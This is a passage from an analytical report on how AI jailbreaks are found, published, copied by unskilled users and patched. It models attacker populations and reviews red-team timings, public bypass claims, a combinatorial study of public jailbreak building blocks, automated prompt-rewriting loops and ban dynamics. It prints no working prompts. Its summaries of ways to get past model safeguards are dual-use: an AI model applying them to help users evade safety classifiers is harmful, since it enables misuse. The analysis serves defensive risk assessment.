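The size of the jump is less certain than its direction. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure but detections by anti-virus software afterwards, and security firms look harder for a flaw once they know about it. The sample is also small and consists of flaws that attackers were already using. Disclosing a flaw also differs from publishing a working attack. They found a release date for a public exploit in only four of the 18 cases, so in the others attackers may have worked from the description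 of the flaw or from the patch.

Three of the 18 flaws also don't fit the pattern, because attackers used them against roughly 20,000, 450,000 and 1.5 million computers before disclosure. One of these was the flaw behind Conficker, a worm that spread itself from machine to machine. An attacker who can automate a technique can use it on a huge scale without sharing it. The nearest equivalent for jailbreaks is a service such as Kriminal, which can sell answers to thousands of customers while keeping its prompt private.

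### Where the comparison breaks down

Jailbreaks, like software exploits, are easy to copy. But a criminal with a Windows exploit can attack millions of computers, and the attack is often complete once the code runs, whereas a person with a jailbreak gets an answer and still has to act on it. The total harm therefore depends on how many people are both willing and able to do something dangerous. The worked example has only 200 malicious novices, so no number of public bypasses could produce a 100,000-fold increase. Jailbreaks are most like exploits in cybercrime, where the model can write malicious code that the user can run immediately.

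Fixes also reach users differently for installed software and hosted models. In 2012 a typical Windows user had to manage 14 separate update mechanisms, according to a study that Bilge and Dumitras cite, and attackers were still exploiting many of the 18 flaws when the research ended. The developer of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once, without users installing anything. In their MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues single out attacks on open-weight models as especially risky to publish because developers can't patch the copies people already have.

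A fast fix for a jailbreak may be incomplete. Programmers can correct the particular mistake behind a software flaw, but a model's refusals depend on a boundary it learned from examples. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has made a similar point about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by strictly separating commands from data, but language models don't firmly separate the two, so prompt injection may never go away entirely. Jailbreaks differ from prompt injection because the user is the one trying to get past the safeguards, but they also work through ordinary language, which no simple rule can sort into safe and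 unsafe.

A finished jailbreak prompt also has no obvious equivalent of Swire's 23-step script, since it may take one step to use. Jailbreaks should therefore spread to unskilled people more easily than software exploits did. But a novice whose prompt stops working is just as stuck as the script kiddie.

Swire suggested that companies could ship the same program in many slightly different versions, so that an attack on one copy would fail on others. Swire compared this to sexual reproduction, which mixes genes so that a parasite suited to a parent may not be suited to the child. An AI developer could try something similar by assigning users to differently trained classifiers. A posted bypass would then work for some readers rather than for all or none of them. Swire warned that varied software might have unpredictable bugs, and differently trained classifiers would probably annoy legitimate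 users in different ways.

### When a lone attacker is the right assumption

The population argument requires at least one person to publish a bypass, but not many. If u is the share of novices who can use a public bypass, a novice is more likely to succeed with one than by searching alone when u × [1 − (1 − pq)^N] is greater than p. When public bypasses are rare, this simplifies to roughly q > 1/(uN). In the worked example uN is 15,000, so public bypasses matter more than novices' own searching if more than about one finder in 15,000 publishes.

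The lone-attacker model works much better when few people have access. If a developer offers a powerful model to only 20 vetted customers, uN is 6, and the lone-attacker model is the better guide unless more than about one in six people who find a jailbreak publish it. These customers would also have good reason not to publish.

Modelling attackers one at a time is also right for bypasses that their finders keep private. Bilge and Dumitras cite prices of $5,000 to $250,000 for an undisclosed software flaw, and note that some buyers pay in instalments that stop if the flaw is patched. A criminal or a spy with a good jailbreak has a similar reason to keep it secret, because the developer would fix it if it became public. To judge what such a person could do, a developer needs to know how long a capable attacker takes to find a bypass without help, which an ordinary red-team exercise measures.

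Attackers who avoid public forums also fit the lone-attacker model, but there may be fewer of them than one might think. Posting on a forum is risky for someone planning a crime, but reading one is much less risky, and a cautious attacker can copy a prompt without speaking to its author.

Some groups fall between the two models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains its members in jailbreaking. The members may share all their jailbreaks, but only within the group. A tester could treat such a group as a small population in which q is close to one, and perhaps add whatever the group can copy from public sources.

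Whether attackers are modelled as a population or one at a time matters less when the harmful task takes much more work than finding a bypass. Suppose a project needs 2,000 hours of work and finding a bypass takes another 40. Copying a bypass saves about 2% of the total, which will hardly change who attempts the project. If the task takes ten hours, copying cuts the total from 50 hours to ten, and many more people might try.

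A difficult task also means that many people who get the answers will fail anyway, but that doesn't always justify ignoring the population. If only one novice in 100 could carry out the plan, the 60 who got help in the worked example would produce 0.6 completed attacks on average. That would be negligible for a minor crime but intolerable for an attack that could kill thousands of people, and relying on the lone-attacker estimate of 0.0002 would then be dangerous.

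### Which premise carries the most weight?

The worked example is more sensitive to the share of novices who can use a bypass than to how likely someone is to find and publish one. If every finder publishes, expected successes are about 60. A tenfold cut in the number of searchers, their chance of finding a bypass or their willingness to publish reduces that to about 24. The effect is the same for all three because only their product, Npq, matters (as long as p is small). A tenfold cut in the share of novices who can use the bypass reduces expected successes to six.

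This difference nearly disappears when publication is already doubtful. Starting from the case where one finder in ten publishes, another tenfold cut in N, p or q lowers the expectation from 24 to about three, and a tenfold cut in usability lowers it to just over two. Even a large mistake about how many people search (N) therefore makes little difference for popular models with weak safeguards. For the most closely guarded requests, where few people search and bypasses are hard to find, every factor matters about equally.

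Developers have the most influence over p. Davies reported that the time experts needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, a 42-fold increase. If p fell by the same factor in the worked example, the chance of a public bypass would drop from 99.3% to about 11%, and expected successes from 60 to about seven. This assumption is generous, because an amateur's chance of success may not fall in proportion to the time an expert needs. But the example shows that stronger safeguards still help a great deal when attackers share what they find, because they make it less likely that any of them succeeds.

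Developers can also lower q by giving people who find jailbreaks a better option than publishing immediately. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic now lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 without a non-disclosure agreement, and publish it after agreeing the timing with the company. The programme pays nothing, so it will appeal mainly to people who want credit. It only delays publication, but a jailbreak should be much less useful to a novice if the developer has fixed it before it becomes public.

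Some recent proposals already include parts of the population argument. Timm and colleagues base their minimum standard for safeguards on "known or readily discoverable" jailbreaks, which requires a tester to ask what other people have found. Quartz (2026) reported that the severity scale Anthropic is developing with other companies has four parts: capability gain, the breadth of that gain, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. The last two are both relevant to the population argument, ease of weaponisation because it seems closest to whether a novice could use the bypass.

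The usability premise deserves the most scrutiny, because if it is false, no amount of searching or publishing can make up for it. The 30% in the worked example is a guess. If the true share were zero, 50,000 searchers and five published bypasses would add nothing to the 0.02 successes that the novices could expect on their own.

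## How soon after a release do bypasses appear and spread?

The harm a public bypass does depends partly on how soon it appears after a model's release. News reports often give a single figure for this, such as "within days", but that figure could refer to any of at least five events: an expert finds a bypass, someone publicly claims to have one, someone posts the method, other people get it to work, or a malicious user gets harmful help with it.

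These events don't always happen in this order, and some may never happen. Experts who work with a developer often find a bypass before the model's release and don't publish it, so a model can launch with a known bypass that no malicious user can get. Criminals can also be using a bypass while nobody online claims to have broken the model, because a criminal who finds one can use it the same day without telling anybody.

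The evidence is best for bypasses found by experts, because developers and government testers write them up. Public claims of a bypass are easy to date but hard to check. There is much less evidence about when other people reproduce a bypass, and almost none about when somebody first uses one to do harm.

### How long experts take

By December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. An expert with enough time could apparently always bypass the safeguards, so the Institute began to report how long this took.

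According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the rise from ten minutes to more than seven hours that Davies reported comes from testing two unnamed leading systems with requests for help with biological misuse. On the earlier system, the expert found a publicly known bypass that still worked, and it got answers to 98% of the requests. On the later one, the expert had to develop a new and complex attack, which worked on 89%.

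Most of the ten minutes therefore went on finding and applying somebody else's public bypass, while the seven hours went on developing a new attack. For a novice, this difference may matter more than the 40-fold increase. Anyone who came across the public bypass could have tried it on the earlier system, but a novice could not have copied the expert's attack on the later one because it was new. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

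Expert testers may also have help that the public lacks. For work on its biological safeguards, OpenAI says it gave the Institute unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and internal guidance on what counts as misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off some protections so that they could attack others separately. Testers who can read why a monitor blocked a request have much less guessing to do than outsiders, who see only the block and may lose their accounts after a few more tries.

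In April 2026 the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI supplied the test requests, all for malicious help with cyberattacks, and reports that the jailbreak worked on every one. It also worked in multi-turn agentic settings, where the model carries out a task over many steps using software tools. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but the Institute could not check whether the final safeguards stopped the attack because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI gave it.

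The fall from seven hours to six doesn't mean that safeguards had got worse. One test was about biology and the other about cyberattacks, and the GPT-5.5 jailbreak had to work over longer tasks. The attackers' tools had also changed. Davies, who calls search time "a pretty rough metric", says his team at the Institute has come up with more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress. In February 2026 the team developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that improves an attack using only the responses that any customer can see. According to CNAS, this method made jailbreaks easier to find again. If so, an expert could do more searching in an hour in 2026 than a year earlier.

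The Institute's test of Claude Fable 5 has the most detailed published conditions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testers had the final launch version of the cyber safeguards and used manual attacks, automated attacks and probing by cybersecurity experts. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model.

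The Institute warned that the hours it spent don't measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks. CNAS's summary omits this warning and the fact that the later success was only partial. CNAS reports only that the Institute extended its jailbreak to agentic work "within days", so a reader could easily conclude that two days of work had bypassed all of the model's safeguards.

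Other testers, who mostly attacked a version of the older Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, had less success. Trajectory Labs found one strategy that got the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The firm had developed the strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards, then needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying established techniques on a ransomware task and failed. Anthropic had said it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That expectation was too optimistic for single questions, but it roughly matched the evidence at launch for complete long tasks.

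For newer models, the published evidence is mostly about whether old attacks still work. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) says the company also retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Attacking models wrote OpenAI's fixed set of test prompts to defeat past GPT models, and half of the prompts came from an attacker not used in Astra's training. Fewer copied jailbreaks should therefore work on launch day, but these results don't show how long an expert would need to find a new one.

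Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for a later model, Fable 5.1. This is reassuring about the worst cases, but it does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

### What people claimed about Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By that Friday, Pliny the Liberator had posted on X that the model was "liberated". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents together to get useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The evidence was screenshots. Pliny also released what was supposedly the model's system prompt, but SecurityWeek describes nothing a reader could paste into a chatbot to get the same answers.

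Anthropic disputed the claim. It told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but hadn't defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses.

The dispute is partly about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic reserves the word for something that gets past the core safeguards and gives real help with a high-risk activity, while many people would also use it for getting a model to answer after it has refused. The two sides also disagree about a fact, whether Fable 5 wrote the outputs, but both could have been sincere. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the request usually goes to Opus 4.8 instead, so a user may get an answer from the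 weaker model in what began as a conversation with Fable 5. SecurityWeek doesn't report which model Anthropic thought had written the disputed outputs. Unlike outsiders, Anthropic can check its logs, but it also had an obvious interest in the answer.

Some reports left out the dispute. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) states as fact that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks.

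0DIN is a programme that pays people who report jailbreaks and other flaws in AI systems. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN ran jailbreaks from its existing catalogue on Fable 5 within hours of release, and that 11 of them worked. The catalogue had produced 91 working jailbreaks against Opus 4.8 and 130 against Opus 4.7. The 11 required no new discovery, so they are more relevant to a novice than an expert's new attack would be.

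However, Hall doesn't say what kind of request the 11 jailbreaks unblocked. Another outside partner tested 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 for Anthropic, using single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and the model complied with none. Both results can be right if the 11 worked on subjects that Anthropic guards less closely, or if they came from private reports to 0DIN and so weren't among the 30 public ones. The fall from 91 to 11 may also be somewhat exaggerated, because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing, and Hall expects the count of 11 to rise. 0DIN sells a scanner that runs such tests, so it benefits if people believe every model needs one.

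Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June in response to a US government order. Hall attributes the order to Pliny's post, but CNAS attributes it to reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. The post and the reports were separate claims with separate evidence, and confusing them can lead readers to believe that the government had confirmed Pliny's screenshots.

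The table lists the main claims, with the best-known earlier case, GPT-4o, for comparison.

| Model and release date | When the bypass appeared | Who reported it | Was the method published? | What is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Within hours of release | Pliny | Yes, as a prompt to copy | It worked until OpenAI patched it, according to VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Before release | AI Security Institute | Not in OpenAI's account | OpenAI confirms that it worked on every malicious cyber request supplied, but the Institute couldn't verify the final fix |
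| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Before release | AI Security Institute | Not in Anthropic's account | Answers to single cyber questions, and some steps of longer tasks |
| Claude Fable 5 | First day (announced 16 June) | 0DIN | No, only a count | 11 old jailbreaks worked, by 0DIN's own count |
| Claude Fable 5 | Within three days | Pliny | Screenshots and an alleged system prompt | Anthropic disputes that it was a jailbreak of its safety systems |
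| Claude Fable 5 | Within days | Researchers at Amazon and other companies | Not in CNAS's account | Anthropic called it "potential" and narrow, while officials called their source highly credible |

Only the GPT-4o prompt was clearly available for anyone to copy. In the Fable 5 cases, people learned that a bypass might exist, but not necessarily how to use it.

### Why a fast claim is weak evidence of fast misuse

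People who announce jailbreaks can choose which requests to show, and have every reason to show ones that worked. Davies thinks this is why social media and developers' documents seem to contradict each other. A developer may report strong protection against biological misuse while people on Twitter quickly post toxic outputs from the same model. Both can be accurate, because companies put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects. Davies also found a wide gap between companies. Some of the latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others took five hours, so a quick claim against one developer's model is weak evidence about another's.

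Even a real answer to a dangerous question may not be very useful. The UK AI Security Institute notes that its success rates measure whether the model complied, not whether the information was accurate or a novice could follow it. In cybersecurity, the length of the task also matters. A single answer about a software flaw is useful, but much less so than getting the model to break into a network step by step. The Institute's experts got Fable 5 to give single answers in hours, but two days later they still couldn't reliably get it to complete long tasks.

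A published jailbreak method can be hard for other people to use if it doesn't come as a finished prompt. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the Institute's researchers had described in a paper, to the Opus 4.8 version of the safeguards. They got some single answers and made limited progress on agentic tasks, but they found no universal jailbreak. Most hobbyists would presumably have done worse, since these testers were professionals.

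Finished prompts spread more easily, though in the 2023 data from Shen and colleagues even these took about three weeks to get from forums to prompt-collecting websites. Nobody has published a similar measurement for the models of 2026. The same delay may not hold today, because a prompt posted to a large audience on X can reach users without a collecting website.

Of the five events, malicious use is the hardest to date. After Pliny's post, Anthropic reviewed recent use of its models and told SecurityWeek that it had found no sign of anyone getting genuinely dangerous content past its safeguards. This is the most direct evidence for Fable 5, but it covers only the first few days, and the review could have missed misuse that monitoring didn't recognise. The reply to Trim's malware guide suggests that criminals reproduce one another's jailbreaks, but a forum post only shows when someone wrote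 about a technique, which may be long after they started using it.

A lack of public claims is also weak evidence that no bypass exists, since criminals have reason to keep a good jailbreak secret and the most harmful early use might never be made public.

### Why a longer expert search may not delay the public much

Suppose that an amateur takes 100 times as long as an expert to find a bypass, and that every hour of searching has the same chance of success. If the expert needs ten minutes, an amateur who searches for an hour a day will take about 17 days on average. If the expert needs seven hours, the amateur's average rises to 700 days, nearly two years, and most people would give up long before then.

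Now suppose that 1,000 such amateurs search independently, each for an hour a day, at times spread around the clock. On average, the first of them will find a bypass after 24 minutes in the easy case and after 17 hours in the hard one. The stronger safeguards take 42 times as long to beat for both the lone amateur and the crowd, but they delay the lone amateur by almost two years and the crowd's first find by less than a day. If the finder posts a usable prompt, the lone amateur can have it the next morning.

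The numbers are invented, and two of the assumptions favour the crowd. One is that the search can be divided up, which isn't always true. If each step of an attack depends on what the attacker learned from the step before, 1,000 people starting from scratch can't finish sooner than the fastest of them. The other is that every amateur has some chance of success. Some may have none against a well-defended model, and adding more of them doesn't help.

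Anthropic's public bug bounty, run with the security company Gray Swan, offers a partial check. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to those on Fable 5, and Anthropic paid for jailbreaks that worked. By 5 June 2026 they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks for single tasks, both relatively simple, and no universal one. If these participants had needed less than about 330 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and each hour had the same chance of success, the odds of finding none in 1,000 hours would have been below 5%. So the true average was probably higher.

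But 1,000 hours is not much for the public. The crowd in the example spends that many in a single day, and Hall says 0DIN's community has tens of thousands of researchers. The bounty's participants also worked under restrictions that real attackers could avoid. They couldn't automate attacks by connecting their own programs directly to the model, or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The bounty rules out a very easy universal jailbreak under those conditions, but the average time to find one could be anywhere from a few hundred hours to more than any crowd would spend.

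When a new model comes out, the public also already has every technique published for earlier ones. If one of those still works, nobody has to search for the first bypass, as in the Institute's ten-minute test. Developers can probably delay the public most by making sure that old jailbreaks fail on the new model, since somebody then has to find a new one. The drop in 0DIN's count of working jailbreaks from 130 to 11 suggests that Anthropic has made progress here, but a novice needs only one that works on the right kind of request.

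Stronger safeguards might also delay publication by more than the extra time experts need to find a bypass. When almost anybody can jailbreak a model, many of those who succeed are hobbyists who enjoy posting the result. When it takes a specialist several days, more of those who succeed will probably be paid testers who have agreed to keep quiet, or criminals who want to keep the bypass working. An expert may therefore still find a bypass within hours of getting access, even if none is published for months or at all.

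## Can an unskilled person use a jailbreak that someone else found?

A public jailbreak helps a novice only if that person can get it to work. The worked example assumed that 30% of novices could, which is really a guess about five conditions at once:

- The novice can find the jailbreak and pick it out from the many that don't work.
- It still works on the model the novice is using.
- It works as posted, or with changes the novice is able to make.
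- It unblocks the novice's own request, not just the kind of request the finder tried.
- It produces enough answers before the developer bans the account.

If 80% of the remaining novices meet each condition in turn, about 33% meet all five. If only half meet each one, about 3% meet all five. Small uncertainties about each condition therefore make the overall share very uncertain. However, a novice who fails with one jailbreak can try another, so the share who eventually succeed may be higher than the share who succeed with any particular jailbreak.

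### Copying a prompt word for word

The clearest example of simple copying is a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that the jailbreak worked unchanged on the new model. Low-skill attackers got past the safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anyone who runs a private copy of the model also has no account that could be banned.

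At the other extreme, none of the 30 public jailbreaks that Anthropic's outside partner tried on Claude Fable 5 worked. How much a novice can gain by pasting in someone else's jailbreak therefore depends heavily on the model.

Success also depends on choosing the right post. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 448 public jailbreaks, leaving out any that forum users had voted down, and tried them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. The models failed to refuse 20% to 29% of the time, depending on the type of jailbreak. Only four of the 448 both got past refusals more than half the time, on average across the three models, and tended to draw out informative answers, so someone picking at random had less than a 1% chance of getting one. These models are long obsolete, but a novice today still has to tell good posts from bad ones.

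### FAR.AI's test of public building blocks

The July 2026 study by Timm and colleagues is the best evidence of how much an attacker can achieve against leading hosted models with public material. They assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks: 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions, 17 ways of transforming text or media, and six follow-up messages. Most came from published papers, public code and online communities, and the team developed a few itself. According to FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes of searching.

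Timm and colleagues usually adapted the jailbreaks they found instead of copying them. Developers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, so the team expected those to work less well, but the technique behind a prompt might still work in a new version. Someone who understands the technique can write that version, while a novice who can only paste is left with the prompts that are easiest to find, which developers are also most likely to have blocked.

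The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. The testers drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand. They tried these on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first ran each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where fewer than half succeeded. They repeated this with 24 new requests, then ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in each remaining domain. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

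| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

Public material was clearly enough to jailbreak the two weaker models. Techniques were picked at random, regardless of how well they work, yet about one combination in 16 was universal against Grok 4.5 and one in 56 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The true rates may be higher, because the automated graders missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers identified.

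Skill still made a big difference. The expert's combinations were universal 77% of the time against Grok 4.5 and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12 and 26 times the rate for random combinations. They were also more useful for other people's requests. Most of the jailbreaks found at random worked in only one domain, while many more of the expert's worked in three or more. A novice who wants help with explosives may get nothing from a jailbreak that someone found while asking about malware.

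Much of the expert's advantage came from knowing which blocks to use and which to leave out. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains, the expert's attacks and the random ones did well in nearly the same places (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the expert did not find a different kind of weakness. Knowledge like this is easy to write down, and if a skilled person posts a finished combination, a novice gets most of the benefit without learning why it works. Timm and colleagues withheld such details from the public version of their report.

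### What the dollar figures mean for a novice

FAR.AI spent an average of $58 per jailbreak it found for Grok 4.5, but that figure applies to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. It doesn't show that a novice could jailbreak the model for $58. A novice who took 15 minutes to collect building blocks would still need to turn them into working prompts and judge the answers.

Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for a single attacker who stops at the first universal jailbreak. This attacker tests each combination on eight requests, then tests the promising ones on about 100 to check that they are reliable. The estimates range from $102 for chemical requests to $206 for cyber requests on Grok 4.5, and from $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

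For a person who needs only one jailbreak, the single attacker's cost of $206 is more relevant than the launch post's $24 for Grok's cyber domain, which is again an average over many finds. The post's $58 figure is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. The post overstates this result by describing $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain, since neither the random search nor the expert found a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

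A novice doesn't always need a jailbreak. When the testers put each request to Grok 4.5 ten times without a jailbreak, it answered 15 of the 180 most technical requests at least once. The graders looked for detailed, relevant answers and didn't check whether they were correct. A novice often couldn't check either, and might spend weeks following bad instructions.

### What novices managed without help

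Yu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 92 people, which is now mainly of historical interest. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at five out of ten or lower, and the researchers called them novices and the rest experts. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with as many tries as they liked and a $15 gift card at the end. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

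The experts got more detailed answers and succeeded more often, while some novices got only refusals. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking for the story outright, which never worked. But many later succeeded, and some invented a kind of disguise that the researchers hadn't seen in any public jailbreak. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference.

This experiment shows that in the early days of ChatGPT, people with little knowledge could often find a jailbreak by themselves, at least for a request the developer didn't guard against very closely. Novices who can do that have less need to copy someone else's jailbreak. The experiment can't show whether novices can use other people's jailbreaks, because the researchers gave participants no examples and told them not to communicate.

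The experts' behaviour is more relevant to copying, because 41 of the 46 imitated public jailbreaks, often reusing the same key phrases. (The paper gives this as 95.3%, but 41 out of 46 is 89%.) Part of their expertise was therefore having already seen other people's work, and some of the novices might have done as well after an evening reading the same forums.

### Are real jailbreaks too complicated to copy?

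If successful jailbreaks were very intricate, novices might struggle to use or adapt them. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for this kind of intricacy in 2.2 million real conversations. Nearly two million came from LMSYS and WildChat, two collections of everyday chatbot use. The rest came from OASST2, another general collection; ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats; and two red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conference.

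The researchers sorted the conversations with software that scores text for toxicity. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's messages were toxic, as a failed jailbreak if only the user's were, and as normal otherwise. They then compared the three groups in a sample of 103,981 conversations on 12 measures of complexity, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability, how predictable the words were and how much the text could be compressed.

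They expressed each difference as Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random message from one group scores higher than a random message from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. A delta of zero means that neither group tends to score higher. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, delta was under 0.15 in size, which they regard as negligible. The largest difference was in length, where delta was 0.20. If ties are rare, a random message from a successful jailbreak was longer than a random normal one about 60% of the time.

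In the WildChat data, which could be followed over time, the complexity of users' messages also stayed roughly constant, while the models' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users have reached a limit on complexity and that there is no endless arms race of increasingly complex jailbreaks.

The toxicity scores are a serious weakness. A polite request for help with a pathogen would count as normal, and an exchange of insults between a user and a chatbot would count as a successful jailbreak. This method is most likely to misclassify the most carefully disguised jailbreaks. The conversations also predate the layered classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2025, which have forced attackers to work much harder.

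Even if the finding is right, it is evidence only against an arms race in complexity among ordinary users. The population argument requires only one good jailbreak that others can copy, and we can learn little about the best jailbreak from an average over 100,000 conversations. Simple jailbreaks would be easier to copy and adapt, but a long one needn't be harder to use, since pasting 500 words is as easy as pasting 50.

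Creo and colleagues warn that researchers might develop more sophisticated jailbreaks that laypeople then copy, and they call the present balance fragile. Specialists have already gone further than ordinary users do, for example in the AI Security Institute's seven-hour attack on biological safeguards.

### When a tool or a service supplies the skill

A novice can use an automated tool to adapt a jailbreak. Yu and colleagues took 766 prompts that had failed in their experiment and had one AI model rewrite them repeatedly while another scored GPT-3.5's answers. Within 100 rounds, 729 of them produced the fake news story. Most of the remaining failures were short, blunt requests. Once someone has built such a system, a novice only has to supply a prompt, even one that doesn't work on its own.

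A paid service such as Kriminal leaves the customer with even less to do, though the service still has to be genuine and answer the customer's request. One skilled operator can then provide the skill that thousands of customers lack.

Something similar is happening in cybercrime. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes an analysis by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre of recent attacks by AI agents. The attackers used common tools against familiar weaknesses, but worked faster and more persistently. They did this by combining ready-made agent software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some of them may never have written or pasted a jailbreak. Much of the skill now comes with the software, though the Centre's account doesn't show how skilled these attackers were.

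### How bans and refusals bring the skill requirement back

Account bans are hardest on people with poor jailbreaks. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability s, and that each failed try gets the account banned with probability b. The chance of succeeding before a ban is:

s ÷ (s + (1 − s)b)

With a 10% chance of a ban after each failure, someone whose jailbreak works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of getting an answer before being banned, compared with 24% for someone whose attempts work 3% of the time. If the developer raises the chance of a ban to 50%, these chances fall to 86% and 6%. A 3% success rate is realistic for a well-defended model. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests models with private sets of attacks, the chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in one attempt was 2.9% for biological weapons and 1.4% for chemical weapons in November 2026.

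Copying a good jailbreak therefore protects a novice from bans as well as saving time. An attacker who repeated FAR.AI's random search on Grok 4.5 in a single domain would send, on average, well over 100 harmful requests before finding a combination that worked there, and about 100 more to confirm it. Someone who copies the result sends none of these requests. Timm and colleagues' cost estimates include the price of the search requests but not the risk of losing the account.

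A working jailbreak can still fail on a long task. Davies describes universal jailbreaks as recipes for harmful processes that take many interactions with the model. If a novice needs 100 answers and each carries a 1% chance of a ban, the chance of getting them all on one account is 37%. At 5% per answer, it is 0.6%. A novice who pastes the same prompt 100 times is easy to spot, while a skilled attacker may know how to ask for less or attract less attention. Resold access weakens this protection, because a banned customer can buy another key.

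The other obstacle is that a model may accept a jailbreak for one request and refuse it for the next. The novice then has to work out what went wrong and rephrase. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compared single prompts with attacks that continue over several turns on 15 models. Single prompts succeeded 2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, and longer attacks succeeded 11% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 3% and 25%. On these two models, an attacker who could carry on after a refusal succeeded five to nine times as often as one who couldn't. Three Amazon models, however, were more resistant to the longer attacks than to single prompts.

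Most people who try to break current models fail, even when they are keen. Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026 drew 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Only 1,179 participants (26%) broke any model. The others may have lacked skill or given up early, but they reasonably represent the people who would have to rely on someone else's jailbreak.

An automated tool could do the rephrasing for a novice, as Yu and colleagues' system did. But the tool replaces skill with many attempts, up to 100 for each prompt in their experiment, and a developer that bans accounts after a few suspicious requests would stop most of those attempts. The novice would then have to keep creating or buying new accounts.

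## What does patching achieve once a jailbreak is public?

A novice can use a copied jailbreak only until the developer blocks it. On a hosted model, the developer usually does this by retraining the classifiers, which takes far less time than retraining the model. How much the patch helps depends on what novices get before it is released and whether it also stops altered versions of the jailbreak.

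### From a post to a patch

A developer has to notice a jailbreak before patching it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's reporting programme covers both new jailbreaks and those already public. The company also hires firms to watch forums and black markets, and runs classifiers over past conversations. These offline classifiers can be slower and more accurate than the ones that check requests live, because no user is waiting for an answer, but they find a jailbreak only after somebody has used it.

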